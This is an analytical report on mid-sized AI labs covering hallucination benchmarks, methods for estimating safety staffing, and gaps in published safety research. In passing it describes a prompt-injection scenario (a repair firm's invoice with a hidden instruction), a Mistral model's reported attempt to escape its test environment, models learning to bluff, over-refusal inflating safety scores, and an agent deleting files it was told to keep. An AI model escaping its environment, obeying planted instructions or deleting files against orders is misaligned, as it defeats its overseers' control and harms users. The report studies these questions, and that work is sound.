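In May, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, ranked Command A+ first for avoiding hallucination (*Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026). Its hallucination rate was 14%, about three percentage points lower than the next model's. But it answered only 9% of the questions correctly, and its index score was −4. The table converts the published rates into results per 100 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable.

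| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not answered | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 1 | 9 | 13 | 78 | 59% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 46% |
| GPT-5, high setting (OpenAI) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |

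When Command A+ answered these hard questions, it was wrong more than half the time, about as often as GPT-5, so its hallucination rate of 14% is not the share of its answers that were false. Its advantage is that it answered much less often, and so made 13 false statements where GPT-5 made 49. A bank might well prefer that, but a model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero and a higher index than Command A+. Declining to answer can hide a lack of knowledge in this test, much as over-refusal can inflate a safety score.

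A copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from 1 November 2026 still lists Command A+ as having the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 14%, behind two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%). Carbon also had the highest index, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. Google has shown that a model can have both broad knowledge and a low hallucination rate, so Cohere can't attribute Command A+'s low accuracy to caution alone. Developers could train on the public part of the question set, but models have done almost equally well on the public and private questions.

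Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but good judgement of its limits may suit systems that can look things up. Most of Cohere's customers use Command in such systems, where poor recall matters less. But the test doesn't show whether Command A+ also declines to answer when a search returns the wrong document. A model might decline to give a date from memory but still repeat whatever date appears in the text it receives.

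### False and hostile documents

If the insurer never removed its 2023 policy, the chatbot may tell the customer that she has 90 days and cite the policy correctly. Both citation figures would be 100%. If she follows the link, she will find that deadline in a genuine company document. She will probably trust the answer more than if it had no citation, but if she appeals on day 75, she will be too late.

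Someone could also plant a document. For example, a dishonest repair firm might send the insurer an invoice with a hidden instruction to recommend only that firm. In its work with Alice, AI21 trained a model to resist this kind of prompt injection.

But the firm could also mislead the model without giving an instruction, by falsely stating that the policy covers repairs only at the firm's own garages. A model that ignores every instruction in a document may still repeat this claim, because its training in grounded generation has taught it to treat supplied documents as evidence. The better it has learned this, the more reliably it will repeat the claim. The insurer can reduce the risk by controlling who may add files, removing expired ones and giving official policies priority over letters from outside. Most of this is ordinary record-keeping, and a better language model can't replace it.

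Grounding can also weaken other safeguards. A Cohere customer who adds documents to make answers more reliable loses strict safety mode.

### Should this work count as safety research?

False statements from a model can seriously harm users who are neither malicious nor careless. A patient may take a wrong dose, a tenant may miss a court date, and a pensioner may move her savings because of a tax rule that doesn't exist. Businesses use models for ordinary questions far more often than criminals ask them for weapons. Cohere's Command A report defines AI safety as measuring and reducing the harms that can come from using a model, including harm to the user. That definition clearly covers a wrong dose, but the report treats RAG separately from safety, and its safety training covers misinformation only as content that someone spreads on purpose.

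Citations also help people oversee a model. An official who has to read a 40-page file to check one sentence will often skip the check, but may well do it if a link leads to the right paragraph. Training a model to admit ignorance is close to work on honesty, which alignment researchers generally regard as part of their field. A model learns to bluff if tests reward confident guesses, and it could learn more dangerous behaviour in the same way if a badly designed test rewards it.

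Reducing hallucination can protect users even if a lab does it to sell products, just as a seat belt protects passengers even if the manufacturer fitted it to win customers. But customers notice wrong answers and complain, so a lab has good reason to reduce hallucination even if it cares nothing about safety. Customers have less reason to complain when a model helps someone defraud a stranger. Spending on accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a lab would also spend money to protect people who aren't its customers.

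A more serious objection is that accuracy doesn't prevent other dangers. An agent could delete files it was told to keep and then truthfully report doing so, which would help its operators find out what went wrong but wouldn't restore the files. Accuracy can also make misuse easier, since accurate information about chemistry also helps a poisoner.

It seems right to count work on hallucination as safety research when it aims to find or reduce harm from false statements, and to keep it separate from work on misuse and loss of control. By that standard, FACTOR and Cohere's citation training reasonably qualify, but Maestro's word limits do not. The case for counting hallucination work as safety research would be stronger if the tests measured harm. AA-Omniscience deducts the same amount for a wrong drug dose as for a wrong version number in a software question, and Vectara's leaderboard counts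 an unsupported adjective the same as an invented diagnosis. A hallucination test could give extra weight to errors that might injure or bankrupt someone, as ROK-FORTRESS does for the most dangerous details. A hospital or bank would learn more from such a test than from a single hallucination rate.

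## What can job advertisements, team pages and author lists reveal about safety staffing?

Papers and test results show what a lab has done about safety, but not how many people do the work. Labs rarely disclose that number. AI21, for example, told the OECD that it had a team dedicated to risk but didn't mention its size. Outsiders have to estimate safety staffing from job advertisements, team pages, professional profiles and the author lists of papers, which all exist for other purposes.

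### What advertisements count

Job advertisements show which roles a lab is hiring for, not how many people it already employs in them. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted vacancies at the largest labs in March 2026. Research made up 12% of the vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 vacancies may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none.

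A lab's vacancies don't show work done by contractors or other parts of its corporate group. Google DeepMind's advertisements reveal little about sales, since Google's sales staff handle distribution. Safety work on Naver's or LG's models could be just as hard to see if another part of the group does it. Cohere buys red-teaming from Alice, so those testers' jobs don't appear among Cohere's vacancies.

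A lack of advertisements is equally hard to interpret. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter analysis, found seven research vacancies at OpenAI across ten named research teams. Its author suggested that the teams might be full, or that the company might be hiring privately or have moved on from research to selling products. OpenAI had an alignment team at the time, but it had no public vacancies.

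The safety figure in that analysis also depends heavily on its categories. The analysis grouped AI safety with content moderation and security engineering, but counted alignment and interpretability as research. The figure therefore includes security engineers and leaves out many of the people most AI safety researchers would count first.

Duplicate advertisements can also distort the figures. jobswithgpt, a site that collects vacancies, warns that its data may count the same role twice. Suppose a lab has 100 vacancies, two of them for safety, and advertises each safety job separately in Toronto, London and Paris. Counting every advertisement would give six for safety out of 104, or 5.8% instead of 2%. If the lab advertised every job in three cities, the total would triple but the safety share would still be 2%.

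*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) took vacancies directly from employers' recruitment systems in June, which avoids the copies on job boards, and found 69 at eight AI safety organisations. The project's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists four more organisations, including Redwood Research, whose vacancies were all missing because their careers pages had no machine-readable feed. Organisations also fill many senior jobs through personal contacts without advertising them.

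Organisations with similar numbers of staff can have very different numbers of vacancies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) roughly estimates the staff of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, at 31 people and that of Goodfire, an interpretability company, at 29. In June 2026 METR had three vacancies and Goodfire had 24. The staff estimates are older than the vacancy counts, but this is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference in vacancies.

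### From vacancies to staff

The figures in the next two examples are invented. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has 100 vacancies, two of them for safety. Applying that 2% share to all staff gives an estimate of 20 safety staff. Even if the vacancies were a random sample of all the company's jobs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%, or 2 to 70 people. A sample of 100 would contain two or more safety jobs only 2.5% of the time if the true share were 0.24%, and two or fewer about as rarely if it were 7%.

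Mid-sized labs usually have fewer vacancies than that, which makes the interval wider. By the same calculation, a lab with 30 vacancies, none of them in safety, could still have up to 12% of its staff in safety jobs.

Counting more advertisements would narrow the interval, but vacancies are not a random sample. The number open at any time is roughly

$$V = S \times h \times d$$

where $S$ is the number of staff, $h$ is yearly hiring as a fraction of staff, and $d$ is the fraction of a year that a post stays open. Suppose the company has 20 safety staff and wants to double the team within a year, while the rest of the company hires 20% of its number. Every post stays open for three months, so $d = 0.25$.

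| Group | Staff | Hires per year | Vacancies open at once | Share of staff | Share of vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 980 | 196 | 49 | 98% | 91% |

Someone who applied safety's share of vacancies to the whole company would estimate 93 safety staff instead of 20. A settled team of 60 that hired three people a year would have less than one vacancy open on average, so on many days the job advertisements would show no sign of it. Posts that are hard to fill also stay open longer, so a lab that couldn't find a single suitable red-teamer might look more committed to safety than one that hired five in a week. High turnover has a similar effect because the lab has to keep advertising for replacements.

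A researcher could correct for some of this by saving a lab's careers page every day and recording when each advertisement appears and disappears. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of this kind, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Even then, an advertisement may disappear because the company cancelled the job rather than filled it.

Labour economists often use job advertisements to infer what existing jobs involve. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) estimated how many people in the United States build AI systems by multiplying total employment in each occupation by the share of its advertisements that involved AI development. This assumes that the same share of existing jobs involves AI development. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this assumption for AI jobs. It is more reasonable for a whole country, where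 one company's hiring spree may offset another's freeze, than for a single lab with a few hundred employees.

Their estimate also depended heavily on how they defined an AI worker. An older method, which counted everyone in certain occupations, gave nearly 28 million. When the researchers looked at the duties in each advertisement, the estimate fell to about 519,000. Job titles were a poor guide, since only 52% of advertisements for data scientists involved building AI. Titles such as "policy manager" or "research engineer" would probably be similarly unreliable for counting safety staff.

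Software can classify job advertisements by the duties they describe, but when the relevant jobs are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct matches, as with Mistral's early prompt classifier. In the researchers' test, roughly half of the advertisements were relevant, and 86% of those their classifier labelled as AI development were labelled correctly. If a lab had only two safety vacancies among 100 advertisements, three others mislabelled as safety jobs would outnumber the real ones.

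### Profiles and team pages

Unlike job advertisements, profiles and team pages describe people who already have jobs. The best-known count of safety staff at the largest labs relied mainly on them. It comes from Olson (2026), a March 2026 Bloomberg column titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the labs declined to provide numbers, so Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to investigate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up at most 3.4% of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees.

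To avoid missing anyone, Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Its definition also covered keeping AI tools secure. These choices raise the count, but it would still leave out employees without informative profiles. Since nobody knows how many employees are missing, the figure of 373 could be too high or too low for a given definition of safety staff.

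OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but none gave a better one. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks", and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This is a fair criticism of any count based on titles. An engineer who filters dangerous material out of training data all day may well belong to a team called "pretraining". But if a company counts everyone whose work touches safety, the total could include most of its engineers. Anthropic gave neither a number nor a definition, so outsiders can't tell how much of the dispute is about missing people and how much is about what counts as safety work.

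*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave much lower figures for the same companies, with technical safety research employing 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It added ten people working on governance at Google DeepMind and ten at OpenAI. For the whole field, including universities, charities and government institutes, it estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in its author's 2022 estimate.

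The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess. They counted only people working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, a much narrower criterion than Glass.ai's. The narrower criterion and some growth between the two counts probably explain most of the difference between 40 and 119 at Anthropic. The author acknowledged that the method could miss people who spend only part of their time on safety.

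Readers found other problems. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new analysis gave higher figures for past years than the 2022 version had, and suggested that the author kept discovering people who had already been in the field. If that continued, this reader said, the true total for 2025 might be 1.5 to 2 times the estimate. The author replied that part of the increase came from a simpler assumption, that each organisation had always been its present size. That helps explain why the figures for earlier years rose, but it doesn't show that the 2025 list was complete. None of the six mid-sized labs appears in either of the analysis's tables, which doesn't mean that they have no safety staff.

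Profiles are also less reliable for companies outside the United States, and all six labs have their headquarters outside the country. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ran a company tracker called PARAT that estimated AI staff from LinkedIn. ETO's *Documentation* advises "extreme caution" with the figures for non-American companies because LinkedIn is less popular in many countries. A count based on profiles could therefore miss more researchers in Korea, for example, than in San Francisco. PARAT never counted safety staff separately. Its staff data dated from late 2024, and ETO closed the tool in May 2026.

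Calculating the share of a company's staff who work on safety requires a correct total headcount as well as a correct count of safety staff. Epoch AI notes that companies report their headcounts only sporadically, and that a newly published figure may be months old. A hypothetical five safety staff at AI21 would have been about 3% of the company before its layoffs in May 2026 and about 7% afterwards.

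### What author lists add

An author list is good evidence that someone worked on a safety project, but not of how long they spent on it. The 11 core contributors to Mistral's *Shieldstral* might work mostly on moderation, or might have returned to other projects when the paper was finished. Interns and outside collaborators may also list the company as their affiliation, and people who test products before release may never write a paper.

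PARAT counted safety papers as well as staff. If authors from several organisations wrote a paper, ETO gave each organisation full credit, which makes companies look more active. The theoretical paper on the limits of alignment therefore counts as one for AI21, although only one of its five authors listed the company. Dividing the credit by author would give AI21 a fifth of a paper, but this assumes that all five did equal work. A separate ETO count of AI safety research credits Microsoft with 86 articles. Some articles in the data lack information about where their authors worked, which makes companies look less active.

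Publication data also lag, sometimes by months or years in ETO's sources, so a lab may still appear to have an active safety group after losing it.

Another approach is to measure safety's share of all publications. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about 12%. A company could publish at that rate with far less than 12% of its staff in safety jobs, because papers are the main output of some researchers but a minor one for most engineers.

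Lennart Finke measured safety's share of individual labs' publications by having a Google language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers as safety, capabilities or other. Safety's share rose at OpenAI and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke warned that the connection between his measure and what he wanted to know was dubious.

Finke's critics agreed. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program had not searched, and listed more than a dozen. Another said that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't show how the language-model teams spend their time. The same critic's more serious objection was that labs rarely publish research that would help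 competitors build better models, so safety may make up a much larger share of their publications than of their work. Finke responded to the first point by saying he would need to make a second version, but a wider search would still miss unpublished work.

At Cohere, this kind of count would mostly describe Cohere Labs and reveal little about the commercial teams. Finke suggested giving more weight to papers with more authors, as a rough measure of effort. That would help with short blog posts, but it would also give too much weight to a paper with 30 volunteer authors.

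### Combining two lists

Since every list misses some people, it is natural to compare two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works on names:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people on the two lists, and $m$ is the number on both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone finds eight safety staff in a lab's papers and six in LinkedIn profiles, with four people on both lists, making ten different people in total. Four of the six people with profiles also appear in papers, which suggests that two-thirds of the whole team does. If the eight people found in papers are two-thirds of the team, it has 12 members, two of them on neither list.

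The method assumes that people named on papers are no more likely than others to have informative profiles. But researchers who publish usually want others to find their work, so they probably keep more informative profiles. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the lab also had eight product testers who weren't named on any papers and called themselves engineers online, both lists would miss them, and the estimate would still be 12 when the true number was 20.

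Other mistakes push the estimate up. If two of the eight authors were interns who had already left, the correct estimate would be $6 \times 6/4 = 9$ rather than 12. Korean names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and missing one match would reduce the overlap from four to three and raise the estimate from 12 to 16. With numbers this small, the method is more useful for showing that people are probably missing from the lists than for estimating how many.

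### What disclosure would add

A lab could settle most of these questions with a short table, provided it explained whom it counted. Suppose a lab has 10 people who work only on safety and 40 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on it. It could truthfully report 10 safety staff or 50. In full-time equivalents it has 14, which includes safety work in other teams without treating every engineer as a safety researcher. The table would also need a date and separate figures for contractors, information security and legal compliance.

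Voluntary promises have been a poor substitute for regular reports on staff and computing power. Mint reports that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for safety research when it announced its Superalignment team in 2023, then dissolved the team within a year. Such reports would at least have let outsiders check whether the company was keeping its promise.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to giving the people responsible for systemic risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. But the Code sets no minimum number of staff and doesn't require companies to publish a headcount. The commitment also applies only to models with systemic risk, so it may not cover a mid-sized lab whose models all fall below the EU's compute threshold. The Code is more useful to regulators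 than to customers or researchers, because regulators can ask a company for details that the public never sees.

Compulsory headcounts would give labs a reason to relabel people. A lab could raise its figure by moving content moderators and security engineers into a department with "safety" in its name, without changing their work. A fixed definition of safety staff and occasional audits would make this harder. Regulators would also need to ask what safety staff are allowed to do, since five people who can delay a release may protect the public better than 50 who can only write a report about it.

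## How many people appear to work on safety at each lab?

Public evidence supports a rough range for Cohere, Mistral and AI21, but only a minimum for Naver. It doesn't establish even a minimum for LG AI Research or Aleph Alpha. The lower end of each range is the smallest team consistent with what the company and its staff have said. The upper end is a judgement, since nothing the labs have published rules out a larger team.

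The vacancies come from copies of job ads on job boards, which can stay online long after a company has filled the job. Cohere tells applicants to check such copies against its own careers page. A copy is good evidence that a lab advertised a role around a certain date, but weak evidence that the role was still open months later.

### Cohere

Cohere's safety team started in 2023, according to *About*, the personal page of a founding member. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, who heads the team, says on her undated page, *About me*, that she accepts interns who are at least a year into a doctorate and can write papers with little supervision. Some Cohere authors on safety papers may therefore be interns.

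The company may not have had any safety specialists before then. A forum commenter looked at Cohere's team page and saw nobody with AI safety, governance or policy in their job title. The comment is undated but mentions Cohere's $40 million funding round, so it was written in 2021 or later. However, the founding member's title is "Staff Member of Technical Staff", which would not reveal a safety job if the page listed titles without teams.

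Cohere's most visible safety vacancy is for someone to train and test models that can use outside resources and take actions. *Member of Technical Staff, Safety for Agents* (2026), posted on 24 March, lists Paris, Toronto, London, Edinburgh, Montreal and New York. Cohere also lets the person live anywhere, provided about half their working day overlaps with British or European hours, so the six cities are possible locations for one job.

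The same advertisement also appears on many job boards. Cohere had published almost the same text in June 2025. One board has a listing for London alone, dated 9 May 2026, and another has an undated listing for New York alone. Another site lists a "Senior" version of the job with the same description, which could be a second position or the same one at a higher grade. The University of Toronto's board, which carried the March listing, has another listing for the job that no longer accepts applications. At the end of November 2026, another board still showed the advertisement, with London first and the other five cities below.

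Judging by their wording, the seven listings appear to represent one or two vacancies. Counting each listing as a separate job would give seven, and also counting each city would give at least 17.

It is harder to say how many people Cohere hired through this advertisement in those 17 months. The company evidently kept renewing it, since the March 2026 version promises "more trustworthy, and more secure" models as well as fairer ones, and by May the text had a new description of the company. Cohere may have hired several people in turn, or it may have struggled to find one, since few people have everything the advertisement asks for: strong software engineering, experience training large models, skill in running data collection with human annotators, and at least one paper at a leading conference.

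According to the advertisement, the new hire will join "a small team" whose existing members work in London, Edinburgh, Paris, Toronto and New York. If each office has at least one member, the team has at least five people. This description did not change between June 2025 and November 2026, so it may be out of date.

Two other roles show that safety work at Cohere extends beyond the department that trains models. In November 2025, the data department advertised for a manager of annotation projects. Cohere's *Safety Operations Lead* (2025) would turn concepts such as harmful bias into instructions for annotators, check the quality of their labels, and supervise outside suppliers. The lead would also hire and manage an in-house team of annotators. If those annotators spend most of their time labelling harmful content, they are safety staff, and including them could make the total much higher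 than the number of researchers alone. Cohere doesn't say how many there are or how much of their work concerns safety.

The other role is in product management. Cohere's *Product Manager, Safety Research* (2026) would turn the researchers' findings into safeguards for North, the company's platform for AI agents. Another job board lists the same job as Cohere's *Product Manager, Safety & Security* (2026), with the same posting date and duties. Someone counting titles would find two vacancies and might then discard the second as information security. They might also count Cohere's *Senior Software Engineer, Secure Agents* as a safety job because it sounds similar to the Safety for Agents job, but its title suggests that it belongs with security engineering.

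Cohere advertised three or four distinct safety roles between June 2025 and March 2026. An estimate of 5 to 25 safety staff seems reasonable, excluding annotators and the Cohere Labs researchers who worked on Aya. The upper end allows for the product and data roles, and for the possibility that Safety for Agents is only one part of the safety team. Cohere has a little over 800 employees, excluding Aleph Alpha, so the range is about 0.6% to 3% of its staff.

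### Mistral AI

In March 2026, Mistral was looking for someone to run its safety team. The job listing, *Lead AI Scientist Safety*, is for a researcher in Paris who will manage the team's daily work and coach "your reports". The plural implies at least two people below the lead. It isn't clear whether Mistral was replacing a previous head or hiring its first.

The company had advertised a more junior job 16 months earlier. It posted Mistral AI's *AI Scientist, Safety* (2024) on 4 November 2024, three days before it launched its first moderation classifier, so some of its staff were already doing safety work. The duties of the two jobs differ considerably:

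| Duty | AI Scientist, Safety (November 2024) | Safety team under the new lead (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | Design and carry out attacks | Research on automated red-teaming |
| Moderation | Tools for Mistral's own products | Classifiers and other safeguards for business uses |
| Safety training | Yes | Yes, including for unfamiliar situations |
| Agents and prompt injection | Not mentioned | Threat models, test environments and defences |
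| Bias and fairness | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Ethics policies | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Complaints and incidents | User reports about content and accounts, and misuse incidents | Safety incident reports |

The 2024 job seems to have been on a very small team of generalists. One person would have attacked the models, built the filters, read complaints about individual accounts and helped to write the company's ethics rules. By 2026, Mistral described a research team with its own programme and a manager. The team had also shifted its focus from what a chatbot might write to what an agent might do inside a customer's systems, which fits Mistral's growing business with large companies.

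Work on bias and fairness may have moved to another team, or Mistral may have stopped treating it as a priority. The 2026 advertisement introduces its list with "include", so the absence of bias and fairness is only weak evidence that nobody works on them.

Mistral requires its safety lead to have at least eight years of experience in AI research or engineering, but considers experience in AI safety desirable rather than essential. This widens the choice of candidates in a field with few experienced managers, but the person who decides which dangers the team studies could be fairly new to AI safety.

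Mistral advertised a third safety job, *Model Behavior Architect, Safety*, in late July 2026. The posting places the new hire on the safety team, but the description is about measuring and improving how models behave in "reasoning, audio, alignment, tools, and other cutting-edge areas". It doesn't mention misuse or harm, and a candidate could qualify through expertise in linguistics and translation. Mistral may have added the team's name to a general description. The job would be included in a count of safety staff by title, but might not be if the count were based on duties.

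The 2024 advertisement also stayed online for a long time. Copies are dated 4 November 2024, 5 November 2024 and 17 February 2025, and a Mistral AI listing with the original job number was still online in August 2026. Its description of the company mentions teams in Germany and Singapore, which the original did not, so Mistral must have updated the text. The job board that hosts the 5 November copy, *AI Scientist* (2024), estimates that Mistral's vacancies usually stay open for about seven weeks, so a listing that lasts nearly two years looks more like an open call for applications than a single vacancy.

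Mistral has also grown quickly. The February 2025 copy, *AI Scientist* (2025), gives the company 201 to 500 employees. In September 2026, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in Mistral, put it at 1,000 to 5,000 and listed 190 open jobs in *Careers at Mistral AI*. If both ranges are right, the workforce at least doubled, and the safety team would have had to grow as much to keep its share.

This evidence fits a range of 2 to 15 safety staff. The lower figure applies if the lead's job was vacant and only two people worked on the team. The upper figure partly reflects the 11 core contributors to *Shieldstral*, although at least one of them, Pierre Stock, has a much broader job as vice president of science. Even 15 people would be at most 1.5% of a company with at least 1,000 employees.

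### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs lists a single email address for safety in its documentation. It invites researchers to propose joint projects there, and asks everyone else to use it to report bad experiences, software vulnerabilities and suspected misuse. Larger companies often split these tasks between a security team, a support desk and a research group. A company with very few safety staff might set up one shared inbox, but that doesn't mean anybody works on safety full time, since a support employee could read the messages and forward the serious ones.

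The company's size is more informative. AI21 has had about 70 employees since its layoffs in May 2026. Bloomberg's count found that safety staff made up at most 3.4% of employees at the largest labs, and the same share at AI21 would be at most about two people. A team of ten would be one employee in seven, which is unlikely at a company that has stopped selling models and relies on partners for much of its safety training and testing.

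AI21's layoffs may have included its chief AI policy officer and the risk team it reported to the OECD in 2025. The evidence is consistent with anywhere from zero to about five people working on safety there.

### Naver

Naver's safety work has moved from a research unit under the chief executive to an oversight unit under another executive. Naver set up the research unit, the Future AI Center, on 1 January 2024 to report directly to chief executive Choi Soo-yeon. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reports that the center was responsible for improving AI technology as well as safety and for developing ethics policies. By that August, Naver (2024) was describing the center as dedicated to AI safety research.

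According to the same newspaper report, the center's head, Ha Jung-woo, "oversees AI strategy with a team of about 100 members". This figure should not go into an estimate of safety staff, because Ha also ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver's cloud company, and the 100 people could easily be his staff there. If they all worked on safety, Naver would have had nearly as many safety staff as the 119 that Glass.ai counted at Anthropic two years later, which seems unlikely for a unit that was two days old.

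Ha still headed the center in late 2024, when Naver quoted him in a statement on AI and human rights. He later left for government. In June, 장 (2026) reported in *하정우, 국가AI전략위로…李정부 AI 삼각축 재편 마무리* that Ha, by then a former presidential secretary for AI, was about to become vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee.

Yoo Bongseok became Naver's chief responsibility officer on 1 February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. In March, Naver created an AI Safety Center in his organisation. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, describes this center as the company's dedicated safety organisation and doesn't mention the Future AI Center. Naver has also added the new center's name to the cover of its 2024 framework as the document's manager, so the new center has clearly taken over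 managing the framework. It is not known whether the Future AI Center still exists under another name or does only technical research.

Under Naver's new three-layer framework, teams that run services such as search and shopping carry out the safety measures, the AI Safety Center gives them guidance and training, and the board of directors makes the final decisions. Most of the people doing safety work at Naver may therefore belong to product teams, and a count of the center's staff would miss them. The reporting line to the board is a strength, but the framework doesn't give the center the power to stop a launch.

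Two people speak publicly for this work. Song Dae-seop, the company's AI safety policy leader, presented the framework at a forum in Seoul on 8 July (박, *네이버, AI탭 안전성까지 챙긴다…‘ASF 2.0’ 공개*). Won Seong-jae, the head of the AI Safety Center, commented on its first results in September (정, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*). Those results include a list of 110 kinds of risk and a tool that scores answers for usefulness as well as harm, so the center probably has technical staff or help from Naver's engineers. Naver doesn't give a staff number, so two is a minimum.

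### LG AI Research and Aleph Alpha

LG's published work shows that people at the institute have spent time on safety, but not how many. Its benchmark has 1,130 criteria for judging answers. One person writing 20 a day could finish them in under three months, and a language model could draft them much faster. A larger group could also have produced the same list after a year of consulting historians and lawyers. The lawyers who check LG's database of dataset licences do legal compliance work, so they don't count as safety staff.

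At Aleph Alpha, the author lists come from explainability papers. AtMan has three lead authors from the company and SCAR has only one author from it, but this difference reflects how the company shared work with TU Darmstadt more than its staffing. Explainability researchers are also a borderline case of safety staff, since some mainly want to reduce harm and others mainly want to help customers understand a product. Samuel Weinbach's new post as chief research officer will cover far more than safety.

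In the table, "not known" does not mean zero. The dates show the period the evidence comes from. Roles are counted if they were advertised at any time in that period, so they may not all have been open at once.

| Lab | Total staff | Public evidence of a safety team | Distinct safety roles advertised | People publicly identified in such roles | Range supported | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
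| Cohere | Over 800, without Aleph Alpha | Yes, since 2023 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 5–25, without annotators or Cohere Labs | June 2025 to November 2026 |
| Mistral AI | 1,000–5,000 (investor's figure) | Yes | 2 or 3 | Not known | 2–15 | November 2024 to September 2026 |
| AI21 Labs | About 70 | A risk team in 2025; not known since the layoffs | Not known | 1, in AI policy (2025) | 0–5 | 2025 to May 2026 |
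| Naver | Not known for model-building staff | Yes, the AI Safety Center | Not known | 2 | At least 2 | March to September 2026 |
| LG AI Research | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | July 2026 |
| Aleph Alpha | About 200 | Not known; explainability research only | Not known | 1, in explainability (2024) | Not known | 2023 to September 2026 |

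## Which safety questions do these labs leave unstudied, and does it matter?

The six labs publish most about harmful or false answers to ordinary users, such as insults, help with a crime or invented facts. They publish much less about models that deceive their testers, help build weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or act on their own as agents. In the table below, "yes" means the lab has published a research paper, or test results with some account of the method. "Partial" means it has published something narrower, such as a literature review or a single score.

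The table draws on the papers, technical reports, model pages and company statements discussed in earlier sections, plus targeted searches for Mistral's safety papers and Cohere's work on biological weapons. It doesn't draw on a full search of each lab's publications or its researchers' own papers, so "None found" is only weak evidence that a lab has published nothing on a question, and it doesn't show whether the lab has done unpublished work.

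| Category | Cohere | Mistral AI | AI21 Labs | Naver | LG AI Research | Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers and bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual reliability | Yes | Partial | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Governance and data records | Yes | None found | Partial | Partial | Yes | None found |
| Inner workings of models | Partial | None found | None found | None found | None found | Yes |
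| Oversight and security of agents | None found | None found | Partial | None found | None found | None found |
| Weapons and advanced cyber risks | Partial | Partial | Partial | None found | Partial | None found |
| Deception and goal-directed misbehaviour | None found | None found | Partial | None found | None found | None found |

Most of the partial entries in the last four rows are based on little evidence. AI21's entry for deception refers to the two rules on loss of control in its code of conduct. Its entry for weapons is one score from Enkrypt, and its entry for agents is the prompt-injection training with Alice. LG published its models' scores on ROK-FORTRESS, and Mistral gave two cyber scores for Large 4. Mistral has no entry for deception because no detailed account turned up of Large 4's attempt to go beyond its testing environment.

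Aleph Alpha is the only lab with a full entry for inner workings, based on research with TU Darmstadt on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The research covered concepts such as toxicity, but not deception. Cohere's volunteers studied the inner workings of Tiny Aya, a far smaller model. Cohere and Mistral have both advertised agent safety jobs, so they may have research under way.

Cohere's entry for weapons is a literature review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which examined the evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier. Three of its 13 authors worked at Cohere and one at Mistral, but the review didn't test either company's models. One study it covers, from the RAND Corporation, gave all teams internet access and some a language model as well, then scored their attack plans. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but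 with 45 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

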